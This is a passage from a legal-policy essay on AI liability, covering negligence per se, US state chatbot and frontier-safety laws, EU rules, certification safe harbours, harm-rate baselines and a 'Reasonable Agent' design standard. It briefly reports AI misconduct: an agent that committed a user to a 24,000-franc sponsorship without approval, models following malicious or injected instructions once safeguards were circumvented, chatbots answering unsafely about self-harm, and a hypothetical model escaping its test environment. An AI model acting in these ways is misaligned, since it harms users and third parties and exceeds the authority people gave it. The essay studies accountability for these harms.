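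Even a firm promise to follow a standard does not automatically create a legal duty to everyone. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts usually ask whether someone relied on the promise or whether the company's actions increased the risk. The claim about halting plans, which relied on a 2024 review, is also out of date. Most of the policies that METR later compared included conditions for halting development, though some companies have since weakened theirs.

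Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary standards are not automatically binding, and Hurwitz and Lu accept that a court may ask whether a developer followed the NIST framework. They disagree about how much failing to follow the framework would prove. The 107 cases support the more cautious view, because even in mature industries courts have usually wanted further evidence of carelessness.

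The records a company creates under a framework may matter more in court than compliance itself. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces a careful company's liability by showing what it considered and why. For the hypothetical chatbot company, the same documents would show that managers knew about the 8% failure rate and accepted it. A good explanation, such as evidence that every available fix made the chatbot less helpful to people in crisis, could help the company's defence. Without one, the records it kept to comply with NIST's framework would be some of the family's best evidence.

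## Laws that set minimum safeguards or reward compliance

Courts usually treat a voluntary framework as evidence of what a careful company would do, but a legislature can give a safeguard more legal force. It can require the safeguard, or it can offer legal protection to companies that adopt it. AI laws use four main mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How it works | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguard | The law names a safeguard, and a company without it breaks the law | California's companion chatbot laws |
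| Duty of reasonable care | The law names a harm, and a court or regulator decides what care the company should have taken against it | Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 |
| Presumption of compliance | Regulators presume that a company following an approved standard meets the law's broader requirements | Article 40 of the EU's AI Act |
| Safe harbour | A company that meets stated conditions gets full or partial protection from liability | Texas's AI law |

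A presumption of compliance helps a company show that it obeyed one law, but an injured person may still be able to sue under another. A legislature can write a safe harbour that blocks such a claim.

### Negligence per se

Negligence per se lets an injured person prove breach by showing that a company violated a safety law, so the jury does not have to decide whether a reasonable company would have provided the missing safeguard. As Hurwitz and Lu explain, the law must aim to protect people like the injured person and to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. The injured person still has to prove that the violation caused the injury.

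Suppose a law requires chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and a company ignores it. The family of a user who died by suicide could rely on the violation in a lawsuit, but a user who lost money on the chatbot's investment advice could not, because the law does not address that harm.

To support a finding of negligence, the violation must also be relevant to how careful the company was. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a man without a medical licence treated a patient and injured her. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer negligence from the missing licence, but New York's highest court disagreed because practising without a licence does not prove that the treatment was careless. An AI company that files a safety report late could similarly argue that the late filing does not prove it was careless about its filters.

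Courts apply the rule most readily to laws that require specific conduct, such as using headlights at night. A law that only requires "reasonable measures" helps an injured person's case less, because the jury still has to decide what was reasonable.

Courts excuse some violations. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a car hit two people who were walking on the wrong side of a New York highway. The court excused them because the correct side had much heavier traffic, so obeying the law would have been more dangerous. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which a company can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

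### Why obeying the law is rarely a complete defence

Most safety laws set minimum requirements. A legislature writes one rule for many products and can't anticipate every danger, so a company that knows about an unusual danger may have to do more than the rule requires. Breaking the rule has a stronger legal effect than obeying it. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, violating a safety statute makes a product defective with respect to the risk the statute addresses.

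The main exception is preemption, where federal law displaces state claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. The US Supreme Court barred the claim because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warning label even though a federal agency had approved the label.

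Hurwitz and Lu conclude that courts rarely infer preemption just because an industry is heavily regulated. AI developers currently have an even weaker argument for preemption, since they have no federal safety standard comparable to the one in *Geier*.

### California's companion chatbot laws

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The enacted text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from offering such a chatbot unless the operator "maintains a protocol" for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details.

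SB 243 lets an injured person sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. It also keeps every other legal duty in force, so an operator that complies with it can still face a negligence claim.

SB 243 does not specify how well the protocol must work. The previous section's hypothetical chatbot, which responded unsafely in 8% of conversations about self-harm, might have a published protocol and a crisis referral. A family could argue that a protocol with so many failures does not meet the requirement. The company could reply that the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to prevent every failure. Even if the company won, the family could still use the 8% figure to support an ordinary negligence claim.

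Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more detailed law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that admit children to provide these safeguards, among others, from July 2027:

- A crisis protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm.
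- Default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change.
- Default settings that turn off notifications and most memory of past conversations.
- Reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious.

The operator must determine users' ages through a state system for sharing age information, or give everyone the protections meant for children. It must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

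These defaults are stricter than some that OpenAI chose, such as the 90-minute break reminder in ChatGPT for Teens, but OpenAI still supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The legislature has decided that protecting children outweighs the drawbacks of these safeguards, so a company could not avoid them by doing its own cost-benefit analysis.

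News summaries of a law can overstate what it requires. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. When the threat is credible and imminent, the enacted text lets operators choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's and giving the child a quick way to contact a crisis line. Operators must notify a parent, where practicable, once they know that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations.

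Children and parents can sue if the lack of a safeguard causes harm, for most of the safeguards, but they cannot sue over a missing risk assessment. Public prosecutors can enforce both the safeguards and the risk assessment, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many smaller companion services.

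The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 also appears to leave a six-month gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward users known to be children, including a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties do not start until July 2027. If a child were injured during the gap, the family could use the deleted duties as evidence that break reminders were feasible and that operators already knew how to provide them.

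New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so an injured person would have to sue for negligence or bring another existing claim.

### Frontier safety policies that companies must follow

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety policies they write. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

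SB 53 requires the company's framework to explain how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards itself, and is then legally bound by those choices. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the state's attorney general enforces SB 53 through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

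SB 53 makes it harder for a company to abandon a safeguard in secret, but it does not stop the company from openly weakening its policy. For example, suppose a developer's framework promises to block requests for help with biological weapons. If the developer quietly turned off the filter that blocks those requests, it would violate SB 53. But it could remove the promise from the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

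SB 53 could still influence negligence cases. The legislature found that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an "industry best practice", and a lawyer could cite that finding as evidence of custom. Using the law for negligence per se would be harder. It concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it does not fit a claim about one teenager's conversations. Even after a catastrophe, a court would have to decide whether a rule the company wrote for itself deserves the same authority as one the legislature wrote.

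Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate an equivalent federal rule for these reports. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule would then be deemed to comply with California's reporting duties, but breaking that rule would violate SB 53.

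New York's RAISE Act similarly requires the largest developers to implement, publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected that its duties for large models were not specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she signed in March 2026, which bring the act closer to SB 53.

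The RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could use it to make the duties more specific as technology changes. Companies operating in both states would then have to check New York's rules as well as their own frameworks.

### General duties of reasonable care

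Colorado's 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, those that influence important decisions such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so its 2024 text is mainly useful as an example of how to write such a duty.

A company that completed a list of tasks, including risk assessments and notices to consumers, was presumed to have taken reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut this presumption with evidence that the company had been careless. For example, a lender might complete its annual assessment but ignore a test showing that its system wrongly rejected applicants from one ethnic group.

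This mechanism can cover dangers that the legislature did not anticipate, but companies may not learn what it requires until a dispute. California's legislators considered a similar duty for companion chatbots. An earlier version of SB 1119 would have required operators to ensure that their chatbots did not pose an unreasonable risk of certain harms to children, according to a summary reproduced by CalMatters (2026). It would also have let families seek punitive damages. The enacted version contains neither provision and relies more on its list of safeguards.

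*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies. It points out that no federal law specifically requires these companies to test for harm to children. It also argues that companies can quietly withdraw voluntary protections, and that teenagers may move to services with weaker ones.

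The group believes that such a duty, combined with mandatory risk assessments, would probably have led OpenAI to find the failures that Common Sense Media reported in ChatGPT for Teens. But a company could run a weak assessment and miss the same failures. The group's case for acting before an injury is stronger, because a right to sue is worth less when the company can't pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after families had sued it over deaths and other harm to teenagers.

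### The European Union's presumption of compliance

Article 40 of the AI Act creates a presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The process has four steps:

1. The AI Act sets a broad requirement, such as adequate human oversight of a high-risk system.
2. A standards body writes a detailed standard for meeting it.
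3. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.
4. Regulators presume that a system following the standard meets the requirement.

A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply only with the legal requirements that the standard covers. If the standard covers record-keeping but not human oversight, a company that sells a hiring system must prove separately that people can oversee it properly. Authorities can also demand changes to a compliant system that turns out to be dangerous.

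European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadlines for the main AI standards. They released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment in October 2025. Companies can comply with the AI Act without a harmonised standard, but they then have to persuade regulators that their own methods meet the Act's requirements.

Slow progress on standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. It moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

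General-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It covers transparency, copyright, and the safety and security of the most powerful models. The Code is voluntary, but developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act until a harmonised standard is available. Unlike a harmonised standard, it does not create a formal presumption of compliance.

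Developers that reject the Code must show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has said it will focus on adherence to the Code when assessing signatories. The Code therefore works as a default, and a company that departs from it has more to explain.

None of this protects companies from American negligence claims. Hurwitz and Lu also doubt that breaking a European standard would prove much in an American court. They compare a company that followed a similar standard elsewhere to a trained doctor without a licence, as in *Brown v. Shyne*, because the missing formality does not show that the work was careless.

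### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

Injured people in the EU will have a separate route to compensation under the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product even when the software runs on the company's own servers, a question that American law has not settled. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data.

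An injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning after release. A companion chatbot for teenagers would therefore need to be safe for teenagers, even if a warning might be enough for adults. A chatbot is not defective just because a safer one exists.

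AI systems can be difficult for outsiders to examine, so the directive helps injured people with proof. A court will presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The company refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm.
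- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption, so breaking a safety rule has an effect similar to California's negligence per se. Following the rule creates no presumption that the product is safe. Postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties probably delays their use in these cases, because a company can't break a duty that doesn't apply yet.

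The directive's state-of-the-art defence lets a company avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Showing that the company and its competitors missed the defect is not enough. A developer that keeps updating a hosted chatbot remains in control of it, so research published after the launch could defeat the defence. EU countries have some freedom to exclude this defence.

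### Safe harbours in Texas and Ohio

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, among other purposes. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The law refers to the latest version of the profile, so NIST could change what this defence requires by revising the profile, without a new vote in Texas.

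This defence gives companies some reason to look for problems, whereas the ordinary threat of a lawsuit can make it seem safer not to know about them. But it applies only when the attorney general enforces this law, so it would not block a family's negligence claim over a chatbot that accidentally encouraged self-harm.

Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law gives companies a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if they reasonably follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's. The law shows that a legislature can turn a voluntary standard into protection from private claims. Copying it for AI would be riskier because the main AI frameworks are new and closer to process standards.

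### Federal proposals

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three leading proposals that month: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, so proving that a particular safeguard was missing would matter less.

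### Private certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a broader safe harbour for companies that voluntarily accept outside oversight. A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that met its certifier's standards would be protected from negligence and other tort claims over harm caused by users who misuse its models.

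The standards are supposed to require more care than the law otherwise would. The developer would lose its protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier found that it was not complying. It would also remain liable for harm that no user caused, such as fraud committed by a model that escaped from the developer's own testing environment.

Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. A power company can be liable for a badly maintained line that starts a fire, but not for a customer who uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball argues that AI will have so many uses that holding developers responsible for all misuse would be similarly unworkable. He also worries that one badly reasoned verdict could disrupt the whole industry.

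Fathom, where Ball is a fellow, adds that verdicts come too late to give companies much guidance on reasonable care. Certifiers could update their standards before anyone gets hurt.

The comparison with electricity is weaker where a developer can see what its users are doing. A power company can't tell which customer is planning a fraud, but a company that hosts an AI model can often detect and refuse a dangerous request. Ball lists this kind of monitoring among the safeguards that frontier developers should provide. To address the problem, he would have the certifier, rather than a jury, decide how much monitoring is enough.

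### Capture and weaker incentives

Developers would choose and pay their certifiers, so certifiers might compete by demanding less of them. Certifiers would also need experts from the AI industry, some of whom might have investments in the companies they would oversee. Either problem could lead to capture, where an overseer serves the interests of the companies it oversees.

Ball suggests making experts sell such investments and limiting the number of staff who come from the industry. The commission could also revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the safe harbour from all of its clients. If one client of a lax certifier caused a disaster, the others would lose their safe harbour too, so companies have a reason to choose a stricter certifier.

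The commission might hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence. There are few frontier developers, so one certifier could cover several of the largest, and revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits, including any that had behaved well. Ball calls this power a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. The commission's regular audits would have to catch minor but persistent laxity.

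The safe harbour could also weaken a developer's reason to go beyond its certifier's standards. Suppose an extra monitoring system costs $3 million a year and would prevent $8 million of harm from misuse. Under the Hand formula, an uncertified developer could be liable for leaving the system out, because it costs less than the harm it would prevent. If the certifier's standards did not require the system, a certified developer would save $3 million by leaving it out, while other people bore the $8 million of harm. The exception for gross negligence might not apply, since the developer could point to its certificate as evidence of care.

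A commenter on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, raised a related objection to his earlier idea of replacing many tort claims with contracts. An injured bystander has signed no contract with the developer and usually has no way to make the model safer, while the developer does. The same problem arises under certification, because if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients could sue only the criminal, who may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

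Ball responds to the general case for lawsuits by arguing that only about half of the money from them reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. But his proposal contains no compensation fund, so those figures are a better argument for creating one than for removing the right to sue.

Ball also offers weaker versions of the safe harbour. One could cover only harm below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. In another, courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless an injured person showed that it left out a cheap and effective safeguard. This second version would preserve more of the incentive to improve on the certifier's standards, though Ball expects that some companies would then not join.

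## Comparing a system's harm rate with people and other systems

A certifier, regulator or court that sets a baseline has to decide how safe is safe enough. One way is to compare an AI system's rate of harm with that of people or other systems doing the same activity. A company could then choose its own safeguards, as long as its system's harm rate was low enough.

### Diamantis's combined rate

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes that the law treat an AI as negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for everyone engaged in the same activity, both people and AIs:

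Combined rate = (harms caused by people + harms caused by AIs) ÷ (activity by people + activity by AIs)

Diamantis rejects comparing an AI only with people or only with other AIs. The first would set too low a standard, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. The second is often impossible, because there are too few other AIs.

An invented example shows how the combined rate works. Human drivers have two accidents per million miles and AI drivers have one.

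| | Human driving | AI driving | Total accidents | Combined rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly human drivers | 90 million miles, 180 accidents | 10 million miles, 10 accidents | 190 | 1.9 |
| Mostly AI drivers | 10 million miles, 20 accidents | 90 million miles, 90 accidents | 110 | 1.1 |

A new company's AI has 1.5 accidents per million miles and has driven too little to affect the totals. It passes when most drivers are human and fails when most are AIs. The baseline became stricter because the safer drivers took over more of the miles, even though each driver's accident rate stayed the same. If the other AIs improved to 0.5 accidents per million miles, the combined rate in the second row would fall to 0.65, and the baseline would become stricter again.

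A large company can't pass just because its own miles are in the total. The combined rate is an average of its rate and everyone else's, so if its rate is higher than theirs, it is also higher than the average. The exception is a company that carries out the entire activity, because it would be compared only with itself.

Under this standard, an injured person would not have to identify a missing safeguard, which was a large part of Mark Walters's difficulty in his lawsuit against OpenAI. But a company that failed to meet the standard would not learn from the result which safeguard to add.

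Some injured people would get no compensation. In the 2024 interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* (Corporate Crime Reporter), Diamantis accepted that a company would not be liable when its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone if its AI caused fewer accidents than the baseline. The victims would be in the same position as the patients in Selbst's medical example.

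The standard also creates a sudden jump in liability. With a baseline of 1.9 accidents per million miles, a company whose cars had 189 accidents in 100 million miles would pay for none of them, but two more accidents, which could easily be due to luck, would make it pay for all 191.

### Whether passing means people are safer

Diamantis argues that the standard would encourage companies to release all the AIs that make people safer overall, and only those. Whether the standard would do this depends on what each new AI replaces.

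Suppose the AI with 1.5 accidents per million miles drives 10 million miles and has 15 accidents. If it replaces human drivers, it prevents five accidents, but under the stricter baseline of 1.1 the company would have to pay for all 15, so it might not release its cars. If the AI replaces safer AIs, it causes five extra accidents, but under the baseline of 1.9 the company would pay nothing. If cheap AI taxis lead people to take trips they would otherwise have skipped, all 15 accidents are extra.

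The standard could become very demanding once AIs do all the driving. If two companies each drove half the miles and had 0.10 and 0.12 accidents per million, the baseline would be 0.11. The second company would be negligent, even though its cars were nearly 17 times safer than the human drivers in the example. It could defend itself under the Hand formula by showing that closing the gap would cost more than the accidents this would prevent, but a comparison with the combined rate doesn't take that cost into account.

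### Activities and harms that are hard to count

Driving suits this approach because people already record miles and accidents. Diamantis expects individual states to adopt the standard first, partly because they collect much of the data. But comparing overall accident rates can mislead. Suppose the 90 million human miles consist of 60 million on motorways, with one accident per million, and 30 million in cities, with four per million, for an average of two. An AI that drives only on motorways and has 1.5 accidents per million miles is below that average, but its accident rate is 50% higher than that of people on the same roads. A fair comparison would have to match the roads, and probably the weather and time of day.

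For chatbots, it isn't obvious what to count. The table compares two invented companion chatbots over a year.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 10 | 6 |
| Users | 1 million | 1 million |
| Conversations | 100 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million users | 10 | 6 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Chatbot B is safer per user, but Chatbot A is safer per conversation. Measuring harm per conversation would also make a company look safer for keeping people talking, which may be part of the danger. Incidents are just as hard to count, because some users of any popular chatbot will harm themselves for unrelated reasons, and a company that investigates carefully will find more cases than one that doesn't look.

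Harms also differ in kind, so an AI can have fewer accidents than people and still cause more deaths. If people have two accidents per million miles and one in 100 is fatal, they cause 0.02 deaths per million miles. If an AI has 1.5 accidents per million miles and one in 25 is fatal, it causes 0.06 deaths, three times as many. Counting deaths separately would show this, but combining deaths, injuries and damaged bumpers into one rate requires someone to decide how much each should count.

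Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that the type of mistake matters as well as the number. Rane wants researchers to design and test models for the behaviour that the law expects of a reasonable person, and to consider whether people could understand a mistake, work around it and limit the damage. Rane notes that a reasonable person would not text while driving. Accident statistics include people who do, so a system can beat the human average without behaving reasonably. This standard is more a research goal than a finished legal test, and it gives courts no figure to apply.

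Some AI systems do things that no person does, such as holding private conversations with a million people at once. Diamantis's standard can use human data when there are too few comparable AIs, but no human data exists for these activities. A court could use the nearest human activity instead, but its choice could decide the case, because a companion chatbot might look safe compared with strangers on the internet and dangerous compared with trained counsellors.

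### AILuminate's reference system

A controlled test avoids some of these problems because every system faces the same situations. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a set of tests called AILuminate. Its safety test for chatbots covers 12 kinds of hazard, including self-harm, violent crime and unqualified medical advice. The official version has 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, and AI models that MLCommons has adapted for the job judge whether each response breaks its rules. The grades depend on how many responses do:

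| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

According to the technical paper, *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons sets the reference using two systems rather than an average of the whole industry. It takes the two best-scoring systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (individual weights), and uses the worse of their scores. At least two small, widely available systems will therefore always earn a Good or better, so a larger company would struggle to argue that a Good is technically out of reach.

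If the two scores were 0.8% and 1%, the reference would be 1%, and a chatbot with 0.9% violating responses would be rated Good. If better small models later brought the reference down to 0.5%, the same chatbot's rate would be 1.8 times the reference, and its rating would drop to Fair. The baseline becomes stricter over time, as it does under Diamantis's standard, but here it depends on the best small models rather than on everyone who carries out the activity.

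MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines a grade of Good as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" for a general-purpose chatbot, given the state of the art. An injured person's lawyer could quote that against a company whose chatbot got a Fair. A court would also be interested in the first results, in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, got a Fair on its own and a Good with a filter that checked its output. So did Mistral's smaller model, Ministral 8B. These models are now old, but testing a model with and without a safeguard can show how much difference the safeguard makes.

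The test is much narrower than real use because it uses artificial prompts and examines single responses, not long conversations. It also does not measure usefulness. A chatbot that refused every request could be rated Excellent, although it would fail a cost-benefit comparison that counted the people it did not help.

*AILuminate* identifies errors by the judging models as its largest source of uncertainty. MLCommons designed these models to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so they wrongly mark many safe ones as violations. The same bias affects the reference system's results, so much of its effect on grades cancels out. Even so, the uncertainty around a single result can cover several grades, and a court should give little weight to a narrow gap between a Fair and a Good.

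A model's safety grade for ordinary use is weak evidence of how safe it is under deliberate misuse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned Good or Very Good grades in AILuminate's standard test, but that every model tested became less safe when people tried to get around its safeguards.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) announced a plan to turn the results into a risk label for buyers and compliance staff. The label is meant to supply measurements that management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 leave out. If large customers began to require a particular grade in their contracts, that grade could become industry custom without legislation. Google and Microsoft back the programme and also sell models it could grade, so buyers would have reason to check who chooses the tests and the reference.

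### The "similarly safe or safer" route in Europe

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also uses reference models, but for catastrophic risks, where there are few or no past accidents to count. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Three conditions apply:

- The developer does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
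- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests of dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk.

The developer must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risk is unacceptable. If the new model qualifies, the developer can skip some of the work that the Code otherwise requires, including having independent outsiders evaluate that risk.

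This is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined, because repeating every test would cost a lot and probably reveal little. But if the original assessment missed a danger, the conclusion about the new model will miss it too. Small increases could also add up if a developer kept replacing the reference with its latest model. Ten successive increases of 2% would raise a test score by about 22%. Comparing every new model with the same reference would prevent this.

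A more capable model that fails to qualify by this route may still be safe enough to release, since better safeguards may make up for its abilities. Its developer has to go through the full assessment instead.

### A government comparison of DeepSeek and American models

Governments have also begun to compare models' safeguards directly. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks of ability, security and other qualities.

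When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

This is good evidence that stronger safeguards were feasible in 2025. If a company had put the DeepSeek model into a customer service agent without further protection, and an attacker had hijacked the agent and exposed customers' records, the company would have had trouble justifying its decision. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models and add filters, so the 94% figure doesn't necessarily apply to products built on the model. Even 8% may be too high for some uses.

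CAISI chose which models and tests to include, and it belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a commercial and security threat. That is a reason for other researchers to repeat the tests, though small changes in method could not explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%. The age of the results is a more important limit, because developers on both sides have since released newer models. A court considering a deployment in late 2026 would need newer results.

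### The Reasonable Agent Standard

All these methods compare results. Another approach is to list the features that a careful company would build in. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for AI agents, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. People who share a plan keep their individual plans compatible, respond to each other and know what the other is trying to do. An agent only appears to do this, so Yao would require its design to enforce it through four features:

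- Constraint verification gates: the agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's approval first. This covers actions that are irreversible, affect other people, or have significant financial or legal consequences.
- Epistemic transparency: when a user might rely on its advice for an important decision, the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- Runtime grounding: during long or sensitive tasks, the agent regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal. A company could do this by making permissions expire or by limiting how many actions the agent can take before it checks in.
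- Forensic logging: the company keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals. If records are missing, a court can draw conclusions against whoever controlled them.

One of Yao's cases shows why the first feature is useful. The New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a talk, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. An approval step before any large payment would probably have prevented this. A rate-based test would be little use to him, because nobody counts how often agents, or human assistants, buy sponsorships by mistake.

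Parts of the standard already exist. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can require approval before they edit files or run commands. Yao objects that these controls address technical risks but may miss legal ones, such as those from signing a contract or publishing an accusation about someone. Yao accepts that knowingly switching on an autonomous mode may shift some of the blame to the user. But allowing an agent to send replies would not authorize it to invent damaging claims about other people.

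A product can have all four features and still be dangerous. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, its users will soon approve requests without reading them. Its confidence scores may also be wrong. Yao acknowledges that grounding is costly and imperfect, and asks only for checks proportionate to the risk. A court would still have to decide how much checking was reasonable, as courts often do, so applying the standard takes more judgment than a list of four features suggests.

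### Proof, gaming and rare harms

Yao argues that features are easier to audit than an AI's outputs, because most judges and juries lack the expertise to judge whether an output was reasonable. This is fairly convincing for approval gates and logs, since Heyneman's lawyer could find out whether the agent asked before it agreed to pay. To use Diamantis's standard, the lawyer would need incident and activity figures for a whole industry, and companies keep much of that data private. Test results fall in between, because an expert can give two chatbots the same prompts without either company's internal data, but has to persuade the court that the prompts resemble real use.

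Companies can game each approach. A company can lower its accident rate by choosing easy roads, or its rate per conversation by encouraging more conversations. It can train a model to do well on a known test, which is why MLCommons keeps its official prompts hidden. Features are the easiest to fake, because a badly designed approval screen looks much the same on a checklist as a good one. Yao's logs can partly help with this. If they show that users approved 99.9% of requests within a second, the screen was probably not protecting anyone.

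Harm rates are hardest to compare when the harm is rare. At the American road death rate of 1997, 1.7 per 100 million vehicle miles, a fleet that drove 10 million miles would have an 84% chance of no deaths. A fleet three times as dangerous would still have a 60% chance. A company would need about 176 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower death rate than the 1997 one. Before then, one death could make a safe fleet look very dangerous, and a record of no deaths would be only weak evidence of safety.

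Testing has the same problem on a smaller scale. AILuminate uses 1,000 official prompts for each hazard in each language. A chatbot that responds dangerously to one such prompt in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of answering all 1,000 safely, but with millions of users it could still hurt many people.

Checking a system's safety features doesn't require waiting for accidents, so it suits rare and severe harms better than comparing harm rates. A court can understand why an agent should need approval before wiping a hospital's records, even if no agent has ever wiped any. But without accidents to learn from, nobody can be sure that the chosen features are the right ones. Harm rates are better evidence for common harms that people already count, such as minor car accidents. A company whose cars crash twice as often as others on the same roads should not escape liability because it installed every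 safety feature on a list.

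## Adjusting the baseline to the company's role, the use and the date

A list of safety features or an acceptable accident rate covers a whole kind of AI system. Before applying either to one company, a court has to consider what that company controlled, what people used the system for, and what anyone knew or could build at the time.

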